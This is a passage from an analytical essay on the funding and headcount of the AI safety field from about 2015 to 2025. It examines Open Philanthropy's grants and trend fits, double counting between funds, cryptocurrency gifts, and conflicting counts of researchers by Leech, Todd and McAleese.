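The Georgetown grant is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy files it under AI risk and made it out of concerns shared by the field. It worried that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races, and it wanted someone to advise them better. But the centre describes its subject as security and emerging technologies and does not present itself as an organisation for reducing existential risk. Much of what it publishes would interest defence analysts unfamiliar with that idea. The whole grant would count if spending were classified by the funder's aims, but most of it would be left out if spending were classified by how researchers describe their own work.

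A total that includes Georgetown should also count its other funders. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a November 2019 grant of $2 million over two years for a programme on AI and cybersecurity. One of the programme's four topics was accident risk in cyber operations. Tallies of effective altruist giving omit Hewlett, so a total drawn from them includes the centre's work only when Open Philanthropy paid for it.

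Estimates are probably most useful if they give totals with and without Georgetown and exclude OpenAI's general support from both. Including Georgetown affects the total for governance research far more than the total for technical research, since the first Georgetown award alone was worth $11 million a year and Farquhar had forecast about $2 million for all strategy work in 2017.

### The trend in Open Philanthropy's awards

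Grilo fitted a straight line to Open Philanthropy's AI awards from 2015 to 2021, adjusted to 2020 dollars, and found that they rose by about $9.3 million a year. The fit was weak, with the line explaining 42 per cent of the variation between years and a p-value of 0.11. If there were no underlying trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would still turn up about 11 per cent of the time. Grilo converted this into 90 per cent confidence that giving had risen, which is a common misreading. A p-value is calculated by assuming there is no trend, so it can't give the probability that there is one.

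The total can also be worked out from the regression, because a fitted line passes through the average of its data. Grilo used the line to forecast awards of $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030. With Grilo's assumed inflation of 1.75 per cent a year removed, both forecasts imply an average of about $31 million a year between 2015 and 2021, or roughly $215 million over the seven years. The nine awards in the table make up nearly three-quarters of this total, and the four to OpenAI and Georgetown make up about 60 per cent.

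The standard deviation of the yearly totals is also $31 million, as large as the average. One would expect such a wide spread from Grilo's data on individual grants. After a commenter asked about the grant sizes, Grilo tested them and found that they were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few very large ones account for much of the sum. One more large award in any year can therefore change the trend.

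The three Georgetown awards make the fitted line much steeper, because such a line is most sensitive to the years at either end and Georgetown received $47 million in the final year. Without its awards, the slope falls from $9.3 million a year to about $2.5 million. Removing OpenAI's award as well raises the slope to nearly $4 million a year, because that award came early and increased the total at the start of the period.

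Without the two awards whose status is in doubt, the total rises from about $1 million in 2015 to about $23 million in 2021. This is better evidence of growth than Todd's $40 million because it doesn't depend on those awards. It still overstates the trend somewhat. Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015, so a series that begins that year includes the funder's growth from zero, and the 2021 figure includes all of an $11 million award that Berkeley was to spend over five years.

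### Broader tallies of effective altruist giving

Maule gathered the public grant records of effective altruist funders into a spreadsheet covering $2.6 billion in grants from 2012 to 2022. Global health received about 63 per cent. Maule grouped AI with pandemics and other long-term risks, so the data give only an upper limit on AI funding.

Maule's 2019 total also differs from Todd's. Todd used the whole database, so his total includes grants on subjects such as criminal justice reform, which Maule left out. Todd also added a guess for unrecorded donations, which Maule did not. Only the guess affects the AI figure. It could account for up to $10 million of Todd's $40 million for AI, so a tally of public records alone should be somewhat lower.

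An update, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), converted all figures to 2025 dollars, which raises the older ones most and so makes growth look slower. To avoid double counting, Maule had removed from GiveWell's records every grant that had Open Philanthropy among its donors. According to the update, this also removed other donors' contributions to some of those grants, so it deleted the duplicates from Open Philanthropy's records instead. Most of the overlap was in global health, so the correction matters little for AI.

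Neither version spreads multi-year grants over the years they cover. One of Maule's commenters described the effect of this in animal welfare, where funding seemed to fall in 2022, perhaps only because the largest groups had received two or three years' money in 2021. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) has since automated the collection of these records. The totals are now quicker to update, but they keep the dates and labels in the funders' own data.

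### Smaller funds and double counting

The table also gives totals for two smaller funds, covering their grants to all causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds in which independent assessors recommend how a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, should give. The Long-Term Future Fund often supports individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals come from Longterm Wiki, and the Long-Term Future Fund's come from its own reports.

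| $ million, all causes | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 1.9 | 5.7 | 19.6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | at least 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The 2019 figure for the Long-Term Future Fund covers a single grant round. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists $875,150 of grants, including $50,000 each to MIRI and Ought, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, and $30,000 to Alex Turner for work on AI systems that accept correction. The 2020 figure is the fund's own total, from its *May 2021* (2021). The 2021 figure is the sum of three payouts, the first of which covers grants made since November 2020.

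Both funds grew quickly, and neither fund's growth depends on a single large award. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about ten times as much in 2021 as in 2019. It distributed $9.6 million in its second round of 2021 alone. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists two donors besides Tallinn: Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, and the Casey and Family Foundation. But the fund supports the long-term survival of sentient life, so some of the money went to risks other than AI, and the share that went to AI may have changed from year to year.

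Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding the two funds' 2021 totals counts that money twice. The error is under 3 per cent of the combined $24.4 million, but it equals 14 per cent of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away that year. Open Philanthropy also gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, and supplied about 40 per cent of its money in 2022. The safest solution is to count only grants to final recipients, not transfers between funds.

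Adding up published grants also misses some private funding. In its first 2021 report, the Long-Term Future Fund said that it had passed two applications worth $120,000 to private funders. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues mention another two, worth $110,000, in *December 2021*. If those donors paid, the money reached AI safety or a related cause without appearing in any fund's list of grants. The sums are small, but they support Todd's decision to add something for donors who do not publish their grants.

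These figures also allow a rough check on 80,000 Hours' estimate of $50 million for 2020. Spread over their terms, the nine large awards contribute about $13 million to that year, and the two funds at most $7 million. Open Philanthropy's other AI grants came to about $60 million over seven years, so they might add another $10 million. The total is about $30 million, even with Georgetown included. Companies, universities and unrecorded donors would have had to provide the other $20 million.

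*Total Funding by Cause Area* also supports this. It estimated all effective altruist giving in 2020 at about $263 million. Long-term causes, of which AI was only one, seem to have received 18 per cent of that, or $47 million.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In 2021, rising cryptocurrency prices led to some very large donations. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency, gave it about $4 million more. MIRI could use $2.5 million of the anonymous gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. Counting the whole gift in 2021 therefore overstates the spending it allowed that year by a factor of about six.

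In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin valued at $665 million, about three times the total Open Philanthropy had awarded for AI risk since 2015. The institute could not have spent more than a small fraction of it that year, and AI was only one of its interests. It also announced a $25 million grants programme with Buterin's support. An estimate of the institute's spending for 2021 could be hundreds of millions of dollars if the estimator counts the gift, tens of millions if they count the programme, or close to nothing if they count only the grants actually paid.

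The best way to measure capacity in the trough years is to count only what the two organisations spent. The gifts matter for what came next, since they gave both organisations years of financial security. Their size depended on how much cryptocurrency the donors held and what it was worth in 2021, and had little to do with public concern about AI. Even a real surge in the field's income that year would therefore be weak evidence that the public had started to pay attention.

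### Dependence on one funder

Open Philanthropy dominated the field's funding throughout. Its large awards alone make up at least three-quarters of Todd's estimate for 2019. With the nine awards spread over their terms, it provided about 64 per cent of the combined total from itself and the two smaller funds in 2020, and 59 per cent in 2021. Both percentages probably understate its share of the three funders' AI spending, because they leave out its smaller AI grants and include the other funds' grants to other causes. Leaving out Georgetown would lower them sharply, though, so the field's core research depended less on Open Philanthropy than the totals imply.

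Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In late 2019 Karnofsky announced a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who would start by providing around $5 million a year for long-term causes. This slightly widened the donor base, but Open Philanthropy still decided where the money went.

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote, when explaining the grant to OpenAI, that they were often reluctant to provide too much of any organisation's budget. They were comfortable in OpenAI's case because it had other large donors, which they said was "less true of other grantees in this space". The groups most dependent on Open Philanthropy were thus the smaller ones devoted entirely to AI safety.

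The field's growth therefore depended partly on one organisation's policy. Open Philanthropy had the money to expand the field faster but chose to wait. In his review of 2018, Karnofsky wrote that it had decided to hold more money in reserve while it worked out its priorities, and that it might not seek to increase its total giving significantly for several years.

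## Counts of technical researchers made at the time

Counting researchers directly avoids the differences in pay that distort the spending totals, but few people tried it. Between 2017 and 2022, most writers gave a round number at or below a hundred, and none of them is known to have counted individuals. The only lists of people in the field date from about 2020. The field then had between 37 and 778 members, depending on which list one uses and whom one leaves out.

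### The round numbers

The earliest figure is from Wiblin's 2017 profile, which also contains the $9 million spending figure. He estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Elsewhere in the profile he describes them as "directly working on the problem", which could include strategy researchers and perhaps support staff. The headcount and the $9 million share a footnote, so both probably came from Farquhar's tally of budgets.

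Farquhar's spending forecast for 2017 implies roughly 30 to 40 full-time equivalents in technical research. At his figure of $300,000 per researcher, the $2.1 million for companies pays for seven. The $2.08 million for technical non-profits pays for about eight, if each costs as much as a research fellow at MIRI. The $1.48 million for universities pays for 15 to 25 people at $60,000 to $100,000 each, not counting any time that professors gave on their ordinary salaries. Strategy and ethics might add another 34 people at $100,000 each. So "fewer than 100" was probably true in 2017, but as an estimate of the technical field it would have been two or three times the likely size.

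Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, told a London conference of effective altruists that probably fewer than a hundred people were working on technical safety or governance "with an eye towards very long-term impacts". He added that the number depended on how you count, and did not give a count. Most of his talk was sceptical, and he thought the published arguments for making AI a priority were far from decisive. He mentioned the small number of people in passing, as one reason to be optimistic about working on it anyway. He may have been repeating the 80,000 Hours figure, which was well known to that audience, or making his own guess.

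The news site Vox gave a lower estimate of about 50 people working full time on technical AI safety. Later writers date this figure to 2020, but it may be older. The EA Handbook's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2020) links to what is probably the same article, at an address dated 21 December 2018, though Vox could have revised the text between those dates. The writers who repeat the figure do not say where Vox got it.

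A 2021 presentation again gave a figure of "fewer than 100", this time counting only people working full time on technical alignment. Garfinkel's estimate four years earlier had the same upper limit, but it could include governance researchers and people not working full time. Both estimates could therefore be correct even if the technical field had doubled or tripled in between.

In a 2022 Twitter thread, Todd argued against the idea that AI safety had become saturated with people. He wrote that there were only about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 in total, up from about 30 in 2017. This is a Fermi estimate based on two round numbers. He later said that it was off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. He raised his figure for 2022 to 300, which he said was more likely to be too high than too low. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) cites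 a separate count for 2022 that also came to about 300.

Todd's 30 for 2017 fits the low end of the range that Farquhar's budgets imply, which is some reason to trust it. His 100 fits 2021 better than 2022, given the missing year. Steady growth from 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2021 would be 35 per cent a year, with about 41 researchers in 2018 and 74 in 2020. Vox's 50 fits 2018 better than 2020. This growth estimate depends on Todd's memory for the starting point and a multiplication he did in his head for the end.

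### Leech's lists of people

In 2020 Gavin Leech set out to show that AI safety was less neglected than such figures implied, because academics were doing relevant work that nobody had counted. To estimate the size of the field itself for comparison, he gathered several overlapping lists.

The narrowest count was based on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Leech found 94 people who had posted there since late 2018. To his knowledge, 37 of them worked on the subject full time. He didn't know the circumstances of some of the other 57, so 37 is a minimum even for the forum.

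Posting on a website is a weak test of whether somebody works in a field. Most authors on the forum post very little. In a curve fitted to six months of its posts in 2022, the number of authors with *x* posts is proportional to 1/*x*^2.3, so about five people post once for every one who posts twice. Counting over a longer period therefore adds many occasional authors and few regular ones. Leech's count, which covered about two years, would have included students trying out an idea and academics with one relevant result.

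The count of 94 would include a hobbyist with one post on the forum but leave out full-time researchers who never posted there. Researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI could publish papers without posting on the forum, and MIRI kept much of its research private in these years, so some of its full-time researchers could be missing too.

Leech's second list drew on the annual literature review by Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reads the field's output to decide where to donate. The 2019 review covered work by about 110 AI researchers, most of whom Leech thought were effective altruists or close to the movement. He estimated that it included about 50 paper-sized pieces of work, or roughly one for every two researchers. The list includes company and university researchers who are missing from the forum, but it counts a co-author who contributed one experiment the same as someone who spent the whole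 year on AI safety. It also leaves out anyone whose project took longer than a year to publish.

The two lists can't be added together because many people are on both. When a later estimator treated the forum's authors as independent researchers, a reader looked up eight of the year's top authors and found that four or five had already been counted under their employers.

Leech also mentioned an AI safety mailing group run by 80,000 Hours, which had 400 members, almost all of them junior. Its size is evidence of how many people hoped to enter the field, though few of the members were doing research yet.

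### A headcount by organisation

Besides collecting these lists, Leech tried to add up the staff of each organisation and got about 300, a count he called extremely incomplete. It received little scrutiny until 2022, when he used it to argue that a forum post, *Even More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, had seriously undercounted full-time technical researchers at 100 to 200. The post's first draft had said "under 1,000", but its author lowered the number after readers complained that it was far too high.

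The author then compared Leech's entries with staff pages. Leech counted 34 people at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the AI safety research group had four members and the institute had 59 in total. He counted 40 at MIRI, which listed nine research staff, and 41 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which listed 24 people, including visitors and assistants. He counted 5.8 at Georgetown's think tank, where the author doubted that anyone did technical alignment work. An intern at AI Impacts added that the organization had never had more than one person working on technical safety, compared with seven in Leech's count.

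These five entries make up about 128 of Leech's total of 300. His critics' figures for the same organisations come to about 40, or somewhat more if MIRI employed researchers it did not list, as one critic thought likely.

Leech explained that his Oxford count included participants in a research scholars programme, which he had wrongly expected to grow, and that his Berkeley count included doctoral students. For MIRI, he had relied partly on well-connected people who told him that the staff page was incomplete. He also took into account that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had not objected when someone suggested a figure between 20 and 50. Some of these choices are reasonable, since a doctoral student who works on alignment every day is a researcher whether or not a staff page lists them. But the Oxford count was partly a forecast because it included people the programme might recruit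 later.

Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Leech's 300 included strategy and policy people, who he thought made up about half the field. That puts his technical total at about 150, in the middle of the range he had called too low. The critics were also using staff pages from 2022 to check numbers from 2020, and both the Oxford institute and MIRI had shrunk in the meantime. Even so, the count was three times too high for some of the field's best-known organisations, which makes it hard to rely on for the rest.

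Leech had no obvious reason to inflate his count, since he was arguing that academic work might contribute as much as the whole AI safety field, and a larger field made that harder to show. His errors are more likely to have come from counting in haste and having nobody to check the entries with.

### AI Watch

The largest number in Leech's collection, 778, came from AI Watch, a public database built by Issa Rice of people who work on AI safety and their organisations. It is convenient for estimating the size of the field because users can search it by organisation. But 778 is a count of everyone listed, and Leech put it in quotation marks because he did not believe it.

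He gave two reasons. Some of the people listed worked on existential risk in general, as one would expect at the Oxford and Cambridge centres, and others were no longer active. People who leave the field stay in a database of this kind until somebody notices and records their departure. The last big update had been in 2018, so by 2020 the list still contained people who had left since then and lacked many who had arrived.

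*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a 2022 profile from 80,000 Hours that used AI Watch for its own estimate, warned that the data might count some people more than once. The moves from non-profits to companies that Farquhar noted made this more likely, because adding up the organisations' totals counts a researcher twice if they are listed under both an old and a new employer.

Many staff of AI safety organisations do no research. In his 2017 profile, Wiblin wrote that around half the staff of even a research organisation do other necessary work, such as accounting, events and management. If that held for everyone in AI Watch, about 390 of its 778 entries would be for researchers, and these would still include duplicates, inactive people and people working on other risks.

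The 80,000 Hours profile went through the organisations one at a time and guessed what share of the listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. This is better than using the database's raw total, but the result depends on many judgements about whether a research agenda is really about AI safety. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from about 100 to about 1,500 people, which is wide enough to allow both for overcounting and for people the database might be missing at some organisations.

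Some readers have attributed a much lower figure of 160 "notable" researchers to AI Watch. When one of them cited it in 2022, another asked where the number had come from.

### Counting from the effective altruism survey

Todd reached a higher number than Leech by starting from the effective altruism movement. In the 2019 survey of the movement, respondents rated their engagement from 1 to 5 and said which problems they were working on. Among those who chose 5, AI received 18 per cent of the answers. In the article that produced the $40 million funding estimate, Todd applied this share to about 2,360 people and estimated that 430 were working on AI. He based his $43 million figure for labour on these 430 people.

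The base figure came from *Rethink Priorities' EA Survey 2019*, which had 926 respondents at levels 4 and 5. To estimate how many such people existed, the researchers checked what share of several groups of known size had responded. Of 28 people polled at three central organisations, 11 had taken the survey. So had about 40 per cent of active users of the movement's main forum and 43 per cent of regular attendees at local groups. Dividing 926 by a response rate of 40 per cent gives an estimate of 2,315 people.

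Todd originally described roughly this number as the people who answered 5, but in October 2021 he added a correction saying that it covered those who answered 4 or 5. He had made the same mistake with an estimate of 6,500, which he described as the people at levels 4 and 5 when it also included level 3. His companion article, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), defines both groups correctly, so he probably mislabelled the figures when he reused them.

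Todd did not recalculate his table after the correction, so it still gives 430 as the number of "5-engaged" people working on AI. Rethink Priorities put the number of people at level 5 alone at 1,140, and 18 per cent of that is about 205. If 430 is meant to describe only level 5, it is about twice as high as it should be, and the value of the group's labour falls from $43 million to about $21 million. If it describes levels 4 and 5 together, it is roughly right, because Todd had checked the level 4 group's answers and found them very similar to those of level 5.

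Respondents at level 4, however, did not necessarily work in the field. Rethink Priorities gave attending a conference, applying for careers advice or organising a meetup as examples of that level of engagement. Level 5 meant heavy involvement, such as leading a local group or working at an organisation aligned with the movement, but only 202 of the 456 respondents at that level worked at such an organisation at the time. About a third of respondents at levels 3 to 5 were students, according to Rethink Priorities' report on engagement in the survey.

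"Works on AI" could describe a doctoral student, an office manager at MIRI, someone running a reading group or a civil servant with an interest in AI policy, as well as a full-time technical researcher. If 44 per cent of the 205 people at level 5 worked at an aligned organisation, as respondents at that level did in general, that leaves 90. If half of those did research, as Wiblin's rule suggests, about 45 remain, some of them in governance. This is too low as an estimate of the field because it excludes anyone at a company or university that respondents did not consider an aligned organisation. But this rough adjustment reduces a figure of 430 to about the size of Leech's smallest list.

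Todd's treatment of multiple answers, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Respondents could name several problems, and he scaled the answers to add up to 100 per cent. The 18 per cent is therefore AI's share of all answers, which is smaller than the share of people who chose AI. If the average respondent named one and a half problems, 27 per cent would have named AI, or about 640 people on Todd's base. This scaling is sensible for estimating labour, because it roughly divides each person's time among their causes, but it means that 430 is not strictly a headcount.

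The survey-based estimate also leaves out researchers who are not effective altruists. A professor who won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015 and kept working on AI safety would count in Farquhar's spending total and might appear in Larks's review, but would have no reason to fill in a survey about a movement they did not belong to. Some senior effective altruists were also missing because they worried their answers would identify them. Adjusting for the 40 per cent response rate corrects for these gaps only if people working on AI were as likely to respond as everyone else.

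### From 37 to 778

The table lists the figures for about 2019 in order of size. They are not all from exactly the same date, and the AI Watch figure mostly reflects 2018.

| Who counts | People |
|---|---|
| Posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 and full time, to Leech's knowledge | 37 |
| Posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 | 94 |
| Published work covered in Larks's review of 2019 | about 110 |
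| Effective altruists at level 5, share working on AI | about 205 |
| Staff of AI safety organisations in Leech's headcount, including strategy | about 300 |
| Members of the 80,000 Hours mailing group | 400 |
| Effective altruists at levels 4 and 5, share working on AI | about 430 |
| Everyone listed in AI Watch | 778 |

The largest figure is 21 times the smallest. Most of that range comes from different rules about whom to count, and very little from uncertainty about facts such as how many people MIRI employed. The number of authors on the forum falls by 60 per cent if only full-time workers are counted. Including anyone who ever joined a relevant organisation gives a number too high for the field to have plausibly grown to by 2019 from Todd's 30 in 2017.

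The evidence suggests that there were between 40 and 100 full-time technical researchers in about 2019. The lower end allows for a few people who never posted or whom Leech did not know to be full time. The upper end is close to Larks's figure of 110, which included part-time contributors. Todd's steady rise would put the field at about 55 in 2019, which is within this range, as is Vox's 50.

The choice of counting rule matters even more in comparisons between years. If Todd's 30 for 2017 is the starting point, the field would have tripled in three years by Leech's count of 94 forum authors, but grown by less than a quarter by his count of 37 full-time authors. The second comparison is fairer, since both numbers refer to full-time technical work, but it understates growth because the 37 includes only people who posted on one website. The survey can't be used to measure growth either, because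 respondents in 2020 did not get the question about which problems they worked on. Only Todd gave figures for two years under one definition, and he produced both from memory in 2022.

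## Estimates for earlier years calculated from later counts

The field was not counted regularly from 2016 to 2021, so yearly estimates have to be calculated from later counts. Stephen McAleese counted about 277 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, and each time he used the dates when organisations were founded to estimate the numbers for earlier years. His first method gives about 25 technical researchers in 2016, and his second gives 108. The estimates differ because of a single assumption about how organisations grow.

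### The count of 2022

McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists 21 named groups, plus a row for everyone else. He used a group's staff page if it had one, and otherwise asked employees, looked at LinkedIn or counted authors. For DeepMind, he collected the publications that the company had tagged as safety and counted their authors. For OpenAI, he had to decide which publications were about safety. He settled on 20 researchers at each company, but thought the true numbers could be as high as 60 at DeepMind and 50 at OpenAI. Counting authors gives too much weight to occasional contributors, as it did with Larks's review.

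The largest entry, 80 "other" people, makes up 29 per cent of the total. They had posted on the Alignment Forum in the previous six months and did not work for any of the listed groups. Some were independent researchers, and others were students or participants in training programmes. McAleese checked the authors by hand after a reader pointed out that his first version counted many of them twice. He still gave this entry a range of 15 to 150.

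The range for the whole field, 99 to 558, runs from the sum of the groups' lower limits to the sum of their upper limits. It would be a 95 per cent interval only if McAleese had erred in the same direction for every group. If his errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the interval would be about 200 to 375. The right width is somewhere in between, because misreading a staff page would affect the estimate for only one group, but too broad a definition of a safety researcher would raise the estimates for all of them.

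McAleese rounded his total to 300, but then wrote that, to be conservative, the right order of magnitude was around 100. Readers could therefore cite the post for either figure.

### The count of 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers about 70 technical groups with 629 full-time equivalents, 604 of them at groups still active. The largest groups were the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, and the AI company Anthropic, with 40. McAleese again used staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and described the final number for each group as an intuitive guess. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. Another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model,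 and might have missed people at companies that were growing quickly.

Judging by the two totals, the field doubled in three years, but the 19 groups that appear in both counts under recognisably the same name grew only from 192 people to 240 combined. Nine grew, three stayed the same and seven shrank. Anthropic rose from 15 to 40, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell from 25 to 10. Some of these changes may only mean that McAleese guessed differently the second time.

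Many of the other groups in the 2025 table were not new. Groups that he dates to 2022 or earlier, but did not name in his first technical count, account for 143 people. A few of those people were probably among the 80 "others", but much of the apparent growth came from a more thorough search.

### Two rules for the missing years

For each group McAleese had a founding year and a present size, with nothing in between. In 2022 he assumed that every group had grown in a straight line from zero. If a group was founded in year *f* and had *S* researchers in 2022, its size in year *t* was

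*S* × (*t* − *f*) / (2022 − *f*).

MIRI, with 15 people and a founding date of 2000, therefore had an estimated 15 × 16/22, or about 11, people in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute had 10 × 11/17, or about 6.5. DeepMind, which he dated to 2012, had 20 × 4/10, or 8. OpenAI, the Berkeley centre and two university groups began in 2016, so they counted as zero that year. The total for 2016 is about 25 people.

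In 2025 McAleese used a simpler rule, assuming that every group had always been its present size. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year he now gave for its founding. His total for 2015 was 56, including DeepMind's 30, ten each at MIRI and the Oxford institute, five at the company GoodAI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Five more groups, with 52 people, brought the total to 108 in 2016.

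McAleese showed the results as graphs. The yearly figures below are recalculated from his tables. They include the results of applying each rule to the other year's table, which he did not do.

| Technical researchers | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth, 2022 table | 25 | 39 | 54 | 80 | 107 | 137 |
| Straight-line growth, 2025 table | 25 | 34 | 44 | 57 | 70 | 86 |
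| Constant size, 2022 table | 110 | 110 | 160 | 160 | 168 | 197 |
| Constant size, 2025 table | 108 | 110 | 134 | 134 | 154 | 264 |

The 2022 rows use a table McAleese made for his growth model. The table adds up to 237 people instead of 277. It leaves out four small groups and still has his first figures for MIRI, the Berkeley centre and the Alignment Forum, which he corrected elsewhere in the post.

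For 2016, the choice of table makes almost no difference. Assuming straight-line growth gives 25 from either table, and assuming constant size gives 110 or 108. This settles most of an argument in the comments on the 2025 post. A commenter noticed that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100, and suspected that he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, in which case the 2025 count might also be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese gave two possible reasons for the increase, the longer list of organisations and the new rule, and the recalculation shows that the rule explains all of it.

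The commenter's suspicion has more support for 2021. The constant-size rule gives 264 people for that year, and 96 of them belong to groups that McAleese did not name in his first technical count.

The field grew between 2016 and 2021 by a factor of 5.4, 3.4, 2.4 or 1.8, depending on the rule and the table. McAleese's own growth rates do not help to choose between these factors. His 2022 estimate was 28 per cent a year, fitted to the period since 2000, and his 2025 estimate was 21 per cent, fitted to the period since 2010. The new rule also raises the estimates for the early years, which flattens the curve, so the lower rate does not mean that growth had slowed.

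The constant-size rule puts all of a group's hiring into its first year. When the rule is applied to the 2025 table, the total rises by 156 people between 2016 and 2021, and 110 of them are at nine groups founded in 2021. These include 40 people at Anthropic, 20 at the training programme MATS, and 18 at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. But McAleese counted only 15 people at Anthropic in 2022. For the four groups from 2021 that he named in both counts, his 2022 figures total 34 people, while the constant-size rule gives 64 for 2021. The straight-line rule errs in the other direction, because it counts nobody at a group in its founding year.

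Neither rule uses any information about the years in between, so the curves would look the same if every organisation had stayed at two people until the end of 2021 and then hired everyone else in a month. The curves therefore cannot show whether existing groups grew during the trough years. The rules also don't allow a group to shrink, though more than a third of the groups in both counts shrank between 2022 and 2025, at least on McAleese's figures.

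The founding dates in the 2025 table suggest that new groups were rare from 2017 to 2020 and common in 2021. Five groups date from 2016, six from 2017 to 2020, and nine from 2021. The six groups from 2017 to 2020 had 46 people in 2025, 20 of them at the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, used that centre as an example of relevant work by people outside the field, and noted that it did not mention alignment or artificial general intelligence. Without it, the groups founded in those four years had only 26 people in 2025.

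But the dates are rough. In 2022 McAleese marked the dates for three university groups as guesses. In 2025 he dated Truthful AI, researcher Owain Evans's group, to 2016. However, Evans was leading a project at Oxford in 2018, and the table already counts the Oxford institute separately.

### Checking the rules against figures from the time

The calculated estimates can be checked against Farquhar's for the end of 2016, which put roughly 11 researchers at MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI combined. For the same three organisations, the 2022 table gives 19 if we assume straight-line growth, and the 2025 table gives 55 if we assume constant size. The second figure is five times Farquhar's, mostly because it counts DeepMind and OpenAI's safety teams at their 2025 size.

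A commenter called Daniel, who had been around the field in 2015, raised the same problem from memory, saying he would have guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high and gave DeepMind as an example of the error. He suggested that a more realistic model would start each group with one person and add to it steadily, which is close to his old rule, but he noted that this would fail for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. DeepMind alone explains the disagreement, since removing its 30 people lowers the 2015 total from 56 to 26, just under Daniel's limit.

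The straight-line rule also agrees better with the other estimates than the constant-size rule does. For 2017 it gives 34 or 39 people, compared with the figure of about 30 that Todd remembered and the 30 to 40 that Farquhar's budgets imply. For 2019 it gives 57 or 80, within the range of 40 to 100 that Leech's lists and Larks's review support, while the constant-size rule gives 134 or 160.

This agreement is partly luck. The rule counts eight people at DeepMind in 2016, about twice Farquhar's figure, and nobody at universities apart from the Oxford institute, although the Future of Life Institute's grants funded research at many of them. A single date can also change the growth estimate substantially. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers joined at the very end of 2016, so that year is a better starting date for the team than the company's founding. Using it lowers the 2016 total from 25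 to 17 and hardly changes the 2021 total, which raises the growth factor from 5.4 to 7.8.

McAleese's count for 2022 suggests that the true numbers for the last years lie between the estimates from the two rules. Applied to the 2025 table, the constant-size rule gives 386 people for 2022 and the straight-line growth rule gives 131. He counted 277 at the time, or 197 without the "others". Much of the shortfall in the lower estimate arises because the straight-line rule assigns nobody to the 14 groups founded in 2022.

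### Organisations missing from the tables

Neither table lists a group that closed before 2021. The 2025 table marks three closures, all in 2024: MIRI's technical research, the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. McAleese compiled his lists in 2022 and 2025, and it is more likely that he had no easy way to find groups that had already closed than that every technical group from 2016 survived until 2021.

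Encultured AI, a small company with two researchers in his 2022 count, is missing from his 2025 table, even from the closures. Together with the three closures of 2024, this means that four of the original 21 groups disappeared within three years, or about 7 per cent a year. If groups had disappeared at that rate after 2016, about a third of those active in 2016 would be missing from a list made in 2022. The growth table includes seven groups for 2016, so the actual number would have been ten or eleven. Four departures are too few for a reliable rate, but they make a rate of zero for the trough years hard to believe.

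The groups missing from both tables include Ought, which Open Philanthropy was funding in 2019, and most of the university teams that won Future of Life Institute grants in 2015. Farquhar's figures put technical spending at universities in 2016 at $1.22 million, nearly all of it outside the new Berkeley centre. That would pay for 12 to 20 people at $60,000 to $100,000 each. Adding them to the straight-line estimate of 25 gives 37 to 45 people for 2016. Even if all of them had left by 2021, the growth factor calculated from the 2022 table would fall from 5.4 to between three and four.

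Survivorship bias is strongest when the lost organisations were old, because they make up a larger share of the early total than of the late one. If McAleese had listed only groups still doing technical work in 2025, he would have left out MIRI and the Oxford institute. Under straight-line growth, his total for 2016 would have dropped from 25 to 13, but his total for 2021 only from 86 to 70. Apparent growth would have risen from a factor of 3.4 to 5.3, although the field's actual history would have been the same. McAleese avoided this error because both institutions were famous, but he would have had no such reminder of a professor with two doctoral students who moved to another subject in 2018.

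The tables can also miss people who never belonged to a safety organisation. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says the 2025 total may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. That is only partly right, as the technical table includes several university groups listed under a professor's name. But McAleese conceded that the many company employees who sometimes work on safety could add up to a significant number of full-time equivalents. The trend is also distorted when an existing group takes up AI safety, because both rules date its safety work from the group's founding, as they did with DeepMind. This counts researchers in years when they were doing something else.

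### 80,000 Hours' estimate of 400

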